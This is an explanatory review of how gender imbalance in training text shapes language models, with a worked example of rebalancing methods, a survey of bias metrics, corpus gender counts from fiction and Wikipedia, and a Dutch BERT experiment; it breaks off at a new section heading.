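# Gender Imbalance in Training Text and Whether Rebalancing Changes What Language Models Learn

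## How a model learns gender associations from text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it predicts the next word or a hidden word in a large collection of text, called a corpus, and is adjusted slightly after each batch of predictions. Whatever it learns about nurses, plumbers, women and men comes from which words appear near which others, not from a dictionary or a list of facts.

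Most large corpora mention men more often than women. They also tend to use different words near each. For example, "she" occurs near "nurse" more often than chance would predict, as does "he" near "plumber". A model learns these associations from its training text, so an obvious remedy is to change the text. Since the late 2010s, researchers have removed, repeated, swapped and rewritten parts of corpora to test whether the resulting models differ. The phrase "gender bias in the data" covers both the imbalance in mentions and the difference in nearby words, which these experiments change separately.

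*Representation imbalance* means that a corpus mentions men more often than women, regardless of what it says about them. A mention is any occurrence of a gendered word such as "he", "woman" or "sister". A *gender association* is a link between another word and one gender, measured relative to how often that gender is mentioned overall. Either can occur without the other. A corpus that mentions men nine times as often as women but describes both in the same words has an imbalance but no associations. If the mentions were equal but all the women were nurses and all the men plumbers, the corpus would have associations but no imbalance.

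*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how often gendered words appear, which can be measured by counting, from what those words are associated with, which should be measured in a way that does not depend on the counts. *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis by van der Wal (2026), makes a similar distinction within the model. A high starting probability for male pronouns would be a sign of "male-as-norm" bias, the treatment of men as the default person, while a link between women and passivity would be a stereotype. The thesis presents these as hypothetical sub-parts of gender bias that may or may not change together.

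### From predicting words to associations

Suppose that many sentences in a corpus begin "The nurse said that", and that "she" follows in three quarters of them and "he" in the rest. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came. If the model gives "she" the probability q and "he" the remainder, the average penalty is

−0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q)

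With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for an even guess (q = 0.5) and 0.65 for an exaggerated one (q = 0.9). It is lowest, at 0.56, when q matches the text's proportion of 0.75, so the training rule pushes the model towards that proportion.

Few long contexts occur twice, though, so a model cannot simply look proportions up. It has to carry over what it found about "nurse" in one sentence to "nurse" in another, and a good part of that happens through word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and training shapes it according to the words that appear nearby. For Word2Vec, an early and much-used method, the link to counting is exact. As *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) recounts, Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that the method, in its simplest setting, fits its vectors so that multiplying the vector of a word w by that of a context word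 c gives their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

This is the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. For gender, the useful step is to subtract two such values:

PMI(nurse, female words) − PMI(nurse, male words) = log [ P(nurse | female words) / P(nurse | male words) ]

The frequency of "nurse" cancels out, leaving a comparison of how often it appears near female words and near male words. Each count is a fraction of its own total, so the totals don't affect the result either. In principle, this makes it a pure measure of association, and *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) proposes it as one. In a 2014 copy of English Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, meaning it was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near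 male ones. Across a list of occupations, the measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of women in each job in the United States. Two kinds of embedding reached 0.71, so plain counting did about as well.

Modern language models also begin by learning how often words occur. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models early in training predicted each word from its frequency alone, then from the single word before it, and only later from subtler patterns. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar progression towards longer word sequences in over 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from several different model designs. A word's frequency, the frequency of the short sequence it completes and its similarity in meaning to the context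 together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words. If pronouns follow the general pattern, a model first learns the representation imbalance, that "he" is more common than "she", and learns gender associations later.

A similar pattern appeared in the one model that van der Wal followed in detail to see how it learned gender during training. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, and it went through about 90 million words of Wikipedia forty times. The thesis scored 54 occupation words by their position along a gender direction, the line through the model's number space that best separates male words from female words. During roughly the first third of the first pass, the best predictor of these scores was how common the occupation word was. Frequency then became a weaker predictor, and the difference in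 PMI began to matter. The scores' correlation with US labour statistics, which the model never saw, rose to about 0.5 by the end of the first pass and stayed there. "Nurse", with 783 occurrences, took on a female score sooner than "receptionist", with 66.

In the same model, one of the 650 numbers in each embedding came to separate male from female words with about 90% accuracy. That number mainly marked words as female, while the information that marked words as male was spread across the other numbers. This asymmetry is what one would expect if male is the default and female is the exception that needs marking.

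### A worked example

The two properties of a corpus respond differently to rebalancing, and a small example can show why. In a constructed corpus with 750,000 male and 250,000 female mentions, "plumber" occurs with 95 male mentions and 5 female ones, and "nurse" with 100 male and 300 female. Plumber is therefore 5% female and nurse 75%. The odds, meaning female mentions divided by male ones, are 1 to 19 for plumber and 3 to 1 for nurse, so nurse's odds are 57 times plumber's.

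Giving every female mention a weight of 3, so that it counts three times, makes the male and female totals equal at 750,000 each. Plumber now has 95 male and 15 female mentions, so it is about 14% female. Nurse has 100 male and 900 female mentions, so it is 90% female. The odds of a female mention are 3 to 19 for plumber and 9 to 1 for nurse, so the odds for nurse are still 57 times those for plumber.

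To see why it must be, write f and m for the female and male mentions near a word, and F and M for the totals in the corpus. Then

log(f/m) = log [ (f/F) / (m/M) ] + log(F/M)

The left side is the word's log-odds of being female. The first term on the right is the word's gender association, which equals the PMI difference above. The second term is the representation imbalance, which is the same for every word in the corpus. For "nurse", the equation is log 3 = log 9 + log(1/3), and for "plumber", it is log(1/19) = log(3/19) + log(1/3).

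A weight of 3 turns f into 3f and F into 3F. The threes cancel in the first term, so no association changes. The second term rises from log(1/3) to log 1, which is zero. Every word therefore shifts by log 3, or about 1.10, which leaves the distance between any two words unchanged. A different weight changes the size of the shift, but the shift is still the same for every word.

This is hard to see in percentages. "Nurse" rises by 15 points and "plumber" by fewer than 9, so the gap between them widens from 70 points to 76. A word with no gender association, say "kettle" with 300 male and 100 female mentions, goes from 25% to 50% female. The weight therefore brings neutral words to 50% but moves "nurse" further from it.

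Another way to rebalance, without weights, is to add to the original corpus a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. The 95 male mentions of plumber produce 95 female ones, and the 5 female mentions produce 5 male ones, for a total of 100 each. Nurse then has 400 of each, and the whole corpus has a million of each. Every word has f + m mentions for each gender, so its log-odds are log 1, and both terms of the equation are zero. Plumber and nurse are both at 50%, and the ratio of their odds is 1.

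### Ways of rebalancing

*Rebalancing* means any change to training text that aims to even out gender. The weight of 3 is an example of *reweighting*, which makes some texts count more in training, by weighting or repeating them, without changing their words. Dropping part of the male text at random has the same effect because it lowers the male share.

Adding a gender-swapped copy of the text to the corpus is called *counterfactual data augmentation* (CDA). In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) give the example of a sentence about a doctor, in which "he grabbed the syringe" becomes "she grabbed the syringe". CDA enlarges the corpus, and doubles it if every sentence has a gendered word. *Counterfactual data substitution* (CDS) keeps the corpus the same size by swapping the words in place, typically in half of the text.

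Other methods are more selective. *Pruning* removes chosen passages, such as those that contribute most to a stereotype. *Neutralising* replaces gendered words with neutral ones, such as "they" or "person", so the passages stay but no longer carry an explicit gender. In the constructed corpus, pruning 80 of plumber's 95 male mentions and 267 of nurse's 300 female ones would leave each word's mentions about 25% female, like the corpus as a whole. This would remove the two words' gender associations but leave the representation imbalance unchanged, whereas the weight did the reverse.

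| Change to the constructed corpus | All mentions, % female | Plumber, % female | Nurse, % female | Nurse's odds ÷ plumber's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 | 75 | 57 |
| Female mentions weighted by 3 | 50 | 14 | 90 | 57 |
| Two in three male mentions dropped at random | 50 | 14 | 90 | 57 |
| Pruned around the two words | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Swapped copy added (CDA) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Random half swapped in place (CDS) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

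The two rows with random choices hold on average.

A developer can apply any of these methods before pretraining starts, or use the altered text for *continual pretraining*, in which a finished model trains further on new text with the same word-prediction task. Meade and colleagues tested CDA through continual pretraining on sentences from Wikipedia. A model trained this way has already learned the original proportions, so the further training has to undo that learning.

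### Where the arithmetic stops holding

The example is a table of counts, and three things separate it from a real model.

In practice, reweighting acts on whole documents, because a single "she" can't be counted three times without also repeating the text around it. A document that mentions women usually mentions men too. Suppose that 60 of the 100 male mentions of "nurse" are in the same documents as its 300 female ones. Giving those documents a weight of 3 produces 900 female mentions and 220 male, so the odds for "nurse" rise from 3 to about 4, instead of to 9. The odds for "plumber", which appears in other documents, would shift by a different amount, so the ratio need not stay at 57 and could rise or fall. The derivation therefore supports only a weaker expectation, that reweighting has no built-in tendency to remove associations.

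Nor are models count tables. They generalise from word to word, and van der Wal concludes that even the small LSTM drew on many more sources of information about gender than PMI captures. A large model does, however, seem to keep something like the two terms of the equation apart. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the output layer of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models that encodes how frequent each word is in the corpus. They split each prediction into a part along this direction, with a strength λ, and a part that the context supplies. Their study is not about gender, but if one applies their formula to two pronouns it reads

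log-odds of "she" over "he" = λ × log(frequency of "she" / frequency of "he") + the contribution of the context

With λ = 1, this has the same form as the equation for the constructed corpus. In the models, λ was high when the context was vague ("In this world, we can find the ...") and fell as the context became more informative ("In the Louvre"). Larger models generally relied less on the frequency term, and for one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, λ fell below zero. Representation imbalance can still matter to a large model that has read a few sentences, because the contribution of the context comes from the same lopsided text. A model whose predictions match that text will produce "he" too often for parity, whichever term the excess comes from.

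Swapping is also incomplete, because a list of word pairs changes "he" to "she" but leaves names and other cues unchanged. A swapped corpus therefore contains women named James, and no real swap reaches the ideal 50% in the example.

### Three kinds of measurement

Researchers need a score to measure how changing the corpus affected a model, and each score uses its own definition of "no bias."

The oldest kind of measure works on embeddings. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of gendered words, such as "man, he, him" and "woman, she, her", and two sets of target words, such as "work, office, profession" and "family, child, parent". For each target word, it computes the average similarity to the male set minus the average similarity to the female set, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It then takes the mean of these differences for the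 work words, subtracts the mean for the family words, and divides by a standard deviation to get an effect size. SEAT, the sentence version, puts the words into bland templates such as "this is a ..." and compares the embeddings of the sentences. Zero means no bias only in the sense that the work words and the family words lean towards men by the same amount on average. If both lean heavily towards men, the score can still be zero because the shared lean cancels, as log 3 does in the worked example. A shared lean doesn't cancel in measures that use the gender direction, because they project one word at a time onto the line between male and female words. In these measures, zero means that the word leans to neither side.

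Embedding-based scores of gender bias can be distorted by word frequency. Valentini and colleagues scrambled Wikipedia so that every word kept its frequency but landed in a random place, which removed any gender associations. Embeddings trained on this text still showed a male bias for common words, which grew with frequency and was large for words occurring about 10,000 times or more. The PMI measure stayed roughly flat on the same text, with a slight male skew. They propose that embeddings reflect the unequal frequencies of the male and female words themselves, since "he" is over three times as common as "she" in Wikipedia. If they are right, a rebalancing that only evened out these totals could lower an embedding score without changing which words appear together.

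Stereotype benchmarks work on behaviour instead. They present sentences in two versions and record which version, or which reading, gets the higher probability.

- WinoBias consists of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as one in which a secretary calls a physician and tells "him" or "her" about a new patient. The model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. Half of the cases fit occupational stereotypes and half go against them, and the score is the difference in accuracy between the two halves. No bias is a difference of zero.
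- CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, one stereotyped and one not. One pair calls a discovery something you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist, or from a male one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher probability, and no bias is 50%.
- StereoSet offers three completions of a sentence: girls tend to be more "soft", "determined" or "fish" than boys. The stereotype score is again the percentage of cases in which the stereotyped completion beats the anti-stereotyped one, with 50% as the ideal. The nonsense completion yields a separate language modelling score, ideally 100%, that shows whether the model handles the sentences at all.

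A score of 50% is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, because a model that guesses at random would get the same score. So would a model that always gave the male version the higher probability, if the male version were the stereotyped one in half of the pairs. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard. Its pairs, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she", contain no other word with a strong link to either gender in the Pile, a widely used training corpus. A pair counts as neutral only if neither version is more than 1.65 times as probable as the other, and a model counts as unbiased only if 100% of pairs are neutral. A model could fail this standard because of representation imbalance alone. A count table from the constructed corpus above would give "he" three times the probability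 of "she" in that sentence, without any association being involved.

The third way is to let the model write freely and analyse the output. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, trained LSTMs on three corpora and generated text from them. They scored each word in both the training text and the generated text as log [ P(word | female words) / P(word | male words) ]. A score of zero means that the word is equally likely to appear near female words and male words. Because the score divides by the total for each gender, a model that wrote almost exclusively about men could still score zero on every word. Detecting that imbalance requires a separate count of male and female mentions.

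Bordia and Bowman also fitted a line to predict the generated scores from the training scores. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly news articles, the average size of the scores was 0.83 in the training text and 0.74 in the generated text, but the slope of the line was only 0.40. The generated text was therefore almost as gender-biased as the training text overall, but the bias was only partly in the same words. Some of that mismatch is probably noise, since scores for rarer words vary a lot by chance.

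These measures often disagree. Van der Wal cites several comparisons from 2021 and 2022 in which scores meant to measure the same bias were not positively correlated. In the thesis's own LSTM, the embedding scores of occupations correlated at only 0.48 with a sentence-based measure of the same occupations. CrowS-Pairs scores also varied a good deal between Pythia models that were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, so a small change after rebalancing may be due to chance.

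Meade and colleagues found that two measures of bias, SEAT and StereoSet, gave conflicting results on whether rebalancing helped. They further trained BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words, on text with swapped gender words. Its average SEAT effect size rose from 0.620 to 0.722, which is worse, while its StereoSet gender score fell from 60.28% to 59.61%, which is slightly better. The measures also conflicted for GPT-2, a small model that predicts the next word, before any change to the data. GPT-2 showed no statistically significant gender bias on SEAT, with an average effect size of 0.113, but its StereoSet score was 62.65%, more stereotyped than BERT's.

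## How often men and women appear in book collections and other corpora

The constructed corpus had three male mentions for every female one. English-language fiction is close to that ratio by some counts and much less skewed by others, partly because some researchers count named characters while others count pronouns or the words that describe a character. The ratio also varies greatly between books, so the choice of books for a training corpus affects its gender balance.

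### Characters in Project Gutenberg

In *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature*, Nagaraj and Kejriwal (2022) studied 2,426 works of fiction from 1800 to 1950 in Project Gutenberg, an online library of books whose copyright has expired. Their software identified the names of people in each book, merged names that looked alike and inferred gender from the first name. The average book had 32 male characters and 9 female ones, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The researchers' university reported the ratio as four to one in a press release, USC Viterbi's *AI study finds that males are represented four times more than females* (2022).

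That ratio counts each character once, so a coachman named once counts as much as a heroine who appears on every page. A language model trains on every occurrence of a word, so pronoun counts are more relevant here. Nagaraj and Kejriwal also counted pronouns, comparing "he, him, his" with "she, her, hers", but their results are inconsistent. They report an average male share of 74% for all the books, but 64% for books by men and 54% for books by women, and an overall average must lie between the averages of its parts. If the two lower figures are correct, male pronouns outnumber female ones by less than 2 to 1, about half the ratio for characters.

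The paper reports the same male share for name occurrences as for characters, 79% in books by men and 64% in books by women. If large supporting casts of men explained the gap, the male share of name occurrences should also be lower than the male share of characters. Perhaps novelists refer to women by pronoun more often than by name, or one of the figures is a mistake.

The character counts are also imperfect because the software sometimes merged different people. In a companion paper, *Dataset for studying gender disparity in English literary texts* (2022), Nagaraj and Kejriwal explain that the software treated two names as one person if their spelling similarity scored at least 0.7 out of 1. This rule correctly joins "Darcy" to "Mr. Darcy", but it also merged George III with George IV. "Mr. Bennet" and "Mrs. Bennet" would score 0.95, so the rule would merge them into one character of uncertain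 gender. The researchers checked 76 merged pairs and judged 72 to be correct.

The choice of books probably matters more than these errors. Project Gutenberg has more than 50,000 books (Gerlach and Font-Clos, 2020, *A Standardized Project Gutenberg Corpus for Statistical Analysis of Natural Language*), so the study covers at most a twentieth of them. Only 14 of the 142 authors in the original collection were women. Books by women averaged 38 male and 21 female characters, compared with 32 and 8 in books by men. If the same averages held in a collection with equal numbers of books by men and women, about 71% of the characters would still be male. The later journal version, *Quantifying Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature using Natural Language Processing* (Kejriwal and Nagaraj, 2024), covers 2,443 texts and again finds a significant disparity.

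### Two centuries of library fiction

In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) measured how much space men and women get in 104,000 works of fiction, mostly dated between 1780 and 2007. Most of the works came from HathiTrust, a digital library built from the holdings of academic libraries. For each character, their software collected the verbs that say what the character does, the adjectives that describe the character and the nouns that the character possesses, such as "her spirits". They then calculated the share of all these words that belonged to women.

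Women get between a quarter and a third of the description in books by men, while the split is much closer to even in books by women. This gap stayed roughly the same for two hundred years.

Women wrote about half of titles in 1850 but only about a quarter in 1950. That alone would have lowered women's share of description, though not by much. For example, if women got 30% of the description in books by men and 50% in books by women, their share of all description would fall only from 40% to 35% as women went from half of the authors to a quarter. Underwood and colleagues found that women also lost some space within books by women over the same period. The overall decline reversed around 1970.

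Library purchasing might have produced this pattern, so the researchers also sampled fiction from *Publishers Weekly*, a trade magazine that listed new American books. Only 56% of that sample is in HathiTrust, and the fall in women's authorship looked, if anything, steeper in the sample. The software's errors are too small to explain the gap between male and female authors. The software finds 83% of female characters and 86% of male ones, and it mislabels some characters, so an evenly split cast would look about 48% female.

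Nagaraj and Kejriwal, by contrast, found no clear change between 1800 and 1950, but their evidence on this point is weaker. They had no publication dates, so they assigned every book to the year in which its author published the most. Their collection also had only 14 female authors, so a fall in women's authorship would be hard to detect.

### How fiction describes women and men

Underwood and colleagues studied gender associations separately from the amount of description, which is a matter of representation imbalance. They trained a statistical model to guess a character's gender from the words attached to that character, after removing names and openly gendered words such as "boyhood". They used 800 men and 800 women from each decade, so the imbalance in the library could not directly affect the model's accuracy. A typical character had about 54 words. Accuracy peaked at about 76% in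 the mid-nineteenth century and fell to about 66% by the early twenty-first, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Between 1850 and 1950, the representation imbalance grew while gender associations weakened. A corpus of Victorian novels would therefore give a language model more even numbers of men and women than a corpus of 1950s novels, but more strongly gendered descriptions of them. Collections of out-of-copyright books come mostly from the period when men and women were described most differently.

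The words used to describe men and women also changed. In nineteenth-century fiction, "heart", "tears" and "mind" were associated more often with women. "House" and "country" were used more often with men, and "chamber" and, later, "room" with women. By the mid-twentieth century, "smiled" and "laughed" were used more for women, and "grinned" and "chuckled" more for men. Descriptions of the body became more gendered, while descriptions of feelings became less so. A model trained on fiction from all periods would therefore learn a mixture of associations, including some that had faded from newer books.

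In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) compared 336 works of science fiction with 700 randomly sampled novels from the same period. They hid the word "man" or "woman" in thousands of sentences and had RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, predict the missing word. In the general novels, RoBERTa predicted a male word in place of "woman" 16.8% of the time and a female word in place of "man" 8.2% of the time. One sentence, from Ursula Le Guin's *The Word for World Is Forest*, describes a society in which women "ran the cities and towns". RoBERTa gave "men" a probability of 0.747 as the hidden word. In a sentence from an 1867 novel about a strong man who "wept like a very child", its top prediction was "woman".

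Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert attribute the asymmetry to RoBERTa's training data, in which the male is often the default. A rough calculation suggests that a general bias toward male words is enough to produce it. Male predictions outnumbered female ones by 5.1 to 1 where "man" was hidden, and female predictions outnumbered male ones by 2.0 to 1 where "woman" was hidden. These ratios would result if the sentences pointed to the correct gender by 3.2 to 1 in both cases and RoBERTa multiplied the odds of any male word by 1.6, since 3.2 × 1.6 = 5.1 and 3.2 ÷ 1.6 = 2.0. The asymmetry is therefore not evidence that novels describe women less distinctively than men.

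Results for science fiction differed only slightly from those for the general novels. RoBERTa predicted a female word for "man" 9.5% of the time. It predicted a male word for "woman" 17.2% of the time, almost the same rate as in the general novels. It chose neutral words such as "person" slightly more often for both genders.

In the second study, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 descriptions of physical appearance, such as "a chiseled jawline", including 96 from novels. They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each feature. For 53% of the descriptions, the ratings leaned significantly towards one gender. The researchers then trained a model to predict such ratings and applied it to LitBank, a set of 100 works of fiction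 from before 1923.

Physical descriptions of male characters leaned masculine and those of female characters leaned feminine, about equally strongly. Male authors gave their male characters slightly less feminine features than female authors did (predicted ratings of 4.06 and 4.22 on a seven-point scale). These predictions reflect how Americans read such phrases today, and Victorian readers may have read them differently. Even so, they suggest that physical descriptions are among the cues that gender swapping leaves in place.

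### Choosing books

Averages over thousands of books hide how lopsided individual books can be. Electrostani's *Gendered Pronouns in Early 20th Century Fiction* (2026), a blog post by a literary scholar, compares masculine and feminine pronouns book by book. The scholar calls the method crude, and the tables list striking examples, so they give a sense of the range but not the typical book.

The ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns is highest in Zane Grey's *The Young Pitcher*, which is set among young men at a school and has 630 masculine pronouns for every feminine one. It is lowest in Dorothy Richardson's *Pointed Roofs*, which is about a young teacher at a girls' boarding school and has 13 feminine pronouns for every masculine one. Adventure stories, westerns and early science fiction tend to have far more masculine pronouns than feminine ones. So does some detective fiction by women,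 such as Agatha Christie's *The Big Four*, which has four masculine pronouns for every feminine one. *Anne of Green Gables* has 3.2 feminine pronouns for every masculine one.

An author's gender does not reliably predict the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns in any one book. Grey also wrote *The Call of the Canyon*, in which a war veteran has to choose between two women and feminine pronouns outnumber masculine ones by 2.4 to 1. H. G. Wells wrote both *The First Men in the Moon*, with 104 masculine pronouns to each feminine one, and *Ann Veronica*, with 1.8 feminine to each masculine. The counts also include pronouns for animals, and Jack London's *The Call of the Wild* reaches 18 masculine to 1 feminine partly because most of its animals are male.

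Combining mostly masculine books with mostly feminine ones is an easy way to balance a corpus's pronouns, but it can strengthen gender associations, just as reweighting whole documents can. If *The Young Pitcher* and *Pointed Roofs* each supplied the same number of gendered pronouns, about 53% of the total would be masculine, which is close to parity. But the corpus would have very strong gender associations, because nearly every "he" would come from a story about baseball and nearly every "she" from one about a boarding school.

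### Wikipedia, BERT's corpus and BabyLM

BERT was trained on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 800 million words of BookCorpus, according to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora* (Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020). BookCorpus is a collection of self-published e-books in which romance is the largest genre, so it differs greatly from the old books in Project Gutenberg or the academic holdings in HathiTrust.

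The original BERT corpus is no longer available, so Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rebuilt it from a copy of Wikipedia and a newer crawl of the same kind of books, with the original proportions and about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In their count, male keywords made up 1.83% of the text and female keywords 1.30%, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

They did the same for the corpus of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on little text. It contains about 100 million words, including speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Male terms made up 2.07% and female terms 1.03%, a ratio of 2 to 1. Gendered terms were about equally common in the two corpora, at 3.10% in BabyLM and 3.13% in the BERT corpus, but a larger share of them were male in BabyLM, which consists partly of language for children.

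The BERT figure is surprisingly even, given that Wikipedia supplied about three quarters of BERT's words. Most Wikipedia biographies are about men, and Valentini and colleagues found "he" more than three times as common as "she" there. One possible reason for the even figure is that keywords can include nouns such as "mother" and "queen", whose ratio may differ from that of pronouns. Another is that fiction probably uses gendered words far more densely than an encyclopedia does, so BookCorpus, the other quarter of the text, could supply much more than a quarter of the gendered words. If romance mentions women more than men, as *Man and Maid* by the romance writer Elinor Glyn does by 5 to 1, BookCorpus may have offset much of Wikipedia's imbalance. Separate counts for Wikipedia and BookCorpus would show whether it did.

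The table converts the main results to a common scale. Its rows are based on different kinds of words, so a difference between two rows may not reflect a difference between the texts.

| Text | What the researchers counted | Male to female | Male share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg fiction, 1800–1950 | Different named characters | 3.6 to 1 | 78% | Nagaraj and Kejriwal |
| The same, books by men | Pronouns | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | Nagaraj and Kejriwal |
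| The same, books by women | Pronouns | 1.2 to 1 | 54% | Nagaraj and Kejriwal |
| Library fiction by men | Words describing characters | 2 or 3 to 1 | 67–75% | Underwood and colleagues |
| Library fiction by women | Words describing characters | Near 1 to 1 | Near 50% | Underwood and colleagues |
| Wikipedia | "He" and "she" | Over 3 to 1 | Over 75% | Valentini and colleagues |
| Rebuilt BERT corpus | Gendered keywords | 1.4 to 1 | 58% | Trhlik and colleagues |
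| BabyLM corpus | Gendered keywords | 2 to 1 | 67% | Trhlik and colleagues |

### Words and characters that are hard to count

English has long used "man" for humanity and "he" for a person of unknown gender. These *masculine generics*, male forms used for people of any gender, raise the count of male words even when the text doesn't refer specifically to men. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert removed generic uses of "man" before sampling sentences, which makes sense for a study of how novels refer to individual men. The case for removing them is weaker when predicting what a language model learns, because the model trains on the same word form either way. The problem is larger in Spanish and Valencian, where a masculine plural is the usual form for a mixed group.

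Other characters have no stated gender. Underwood and colleagues left out first-person narrators, because "I" has no gender, and their software misses people who appear only under labels such as "the footman". If 60% of a book's characters are men, 20% are women and 20% could be either, leaving out the last group raises the reported male share to 75%. This group can be large even when researchers have information beyond the text. *Boys don't cry (or kiss or dance)*, a study of film scripts, used cast lists, names, pronouns and a list of gendered nouns, but still found no gender for 28% of about 2.1 million character instances.

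"They" is also hard to count by gender because it can refer to one person or to several. Nagaraj and Kejriwal found no established software that could tell the two uses apart, so they counted only "he" and "she" and their other forms. Dutch uses "zij", or its short form "ze", for both "she" and "they", so a simple search for female pronouns also finds references to groups of men. The verb often shows which is meant, as in "zij loopt" ("she walks") and "zij lopen" ("they walk"). Searches for male pronouns have a similar problem with "zijn", which means both "his" and "to be". Any gender count of Dutch text, such as the books in the SoNaR corpus, depends on how well the software separates these meanings.

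## A Dutch model trained on 508 unbalanced books

Finding out what a model learns from unbalanced text requires training one, because counts of men and women only describe the text. For *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books from the SoNaR corpus, about 26 million words, and deliberately kept the books' natural gender imbalance. The model had no other training data, so any gender association it acquired had to come from these books.

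Klein and colleagues do not report a ratio of male to female mentions, but some of their word counts give some idea of it. The Dutch word for "baron" occurs 136 times and "baroness" 8 times, while "duke" occurs 176 times and "duchess" 37. Family words are more even. "Stepfather" occurs 61 times and "stepmother" 44, and "mother-in-law" is more common than "father-in-law".

### From word pairs to a gender direction

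Training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the text, and the researchers saved checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint, they followed the same steps:

1. They searched the training text for gendered word pairs such as "vader" and "moeder" (father and mother). They left out ambiguous words such as "zij" and "haar", which means both "her" and "hair".
2. They kept at most 200 occurrences of each word, which gave them 5,170 male and 4,798 female occurrences.
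3. They recorded the 768 numbers that the model's last layer produced for each occurrence. These numbers depend on the rest of the sentence, whereas Word2Vec gives a word the same embedding everywhere.
4. They trained a linear classifier to tell the male occurrences from the female ones. It finds a flat boundary between the two groups, and the gender direction runs at right angles to that boundary.

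The test words were not among the classifier's training examples, so it couldn't succeed by memorising that "moeder" is female. Its accuracy started at about 50%, which is chance, and passed 68% by the end of the second epoch. From about epoch 20, it stayed just above 92%. The model also suddenly got better at predicting hidden words between epochs 16 and 20, so it may have learned gender along with much else about Dutch.

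The cap of 200 gives the classifier equal numbers of examples of "man" and "vrouw" (woman), but BERT had already trained on every occurrence of both words in the books. The high accuracy therefore shows that the model distinguishes male from female words, but it does not show whether their unequal numbers affected how the model treats other words.

### Is male information more spread out?

Klein and colleagues also found that the best single number out of the 768 separated male from female words with 77% accuracy. Removing it hardly affected the full classifier, which stayed above 92%, so the model encodes gender in many of these numbers.

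They then trained a separate classifier on each number and recorded the share of male words and the share of female words it recognised. Many classifiers recognised a high share of the male words, but the share of female words varied much more, from under 10% to 74%. The researchers conclude that male information is spread across many dimensions and female information is concentrated in a few, with male as the unmarked default.

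This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a number can seem to carry information about male words when it carries none about gender. A classifier that sees only such a number can do no better than give every word the more common label. In this word list, 52% of the occurrences are male, so the classifier would label every word male, recognising all of the male words and none of the female ones. The numbers for which the classifier recognised under 10% of female words may be uninformative in this way. Averaging the shares of male and female words recognised for each number would help to check this, since an uninformative number would score 50%.

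### Women plumbers and male nurses

The main experiment used 5,148 short sentences of the form "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"), with subjects such as "he", "the aunt" and "the grandfather". The researchers took the jobs from Dutch labour statistics for 2024 and classed a job as stereotypically female if more than half of its workers were women. Women make up 87% of nurses, for example, and 5% of truck drivers.

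Many Dutch job nouns have two forms. "Verpleger" (nurse) is historically male but can now refer to anyone, while "verpleegster", which has a suffix, refers only to women. The test sentences paired female subjects with both forms and male subjects only with the form without the suffix. The researchers measured where each job word fell along the gender direction and counted the sentence as correct if the word was on the same side of the boundary as the subject's gender.

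Accuracy was 82.5% when the pairing fitted the stereotype and 43.7% when it reversed it. These averages combine very different results:

| Subject | Form of the job noun | Stereotyped pairing | Reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | With female suffix | 97% | 83% |
| Woman | Unmarked | 60% | 9% |
| Man | Unmarked | 93% | 40% |

Job words with a female suffix almost always fell on the female side, even for jobs done mostly by men. Without the suffix, the word for a woman in such a job fell on the female side only 9% of the time. Klein and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the difference to the suffix alone, because their gender direction mixes word forms with stereotypes. Some words that define the direction, such as "prinses" (princess) and "koningin" (queen), have the same endings as some female job nouns. But most female job nouns have other endings, so shared endings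 can explain only part of the result.

The results for unmarked nouns are clearer when expressed as the share of sentences the model gave a female reading, rather than as accuracy. For instance, an accuracy of 40% for men in mostly female jobs means that the model gave the other 60% of those sentences a female reading.

| Unmarked job noun | Female reading after a female subject | Female reading after a male subject |
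|---|---|---|
| Job done mostly by women | 60% | 60% |
| Job done mostly by men | 9% | 7% |

On average, the subject made almost no difference. What mattered was the job.

### A male default explains only part of the pattern

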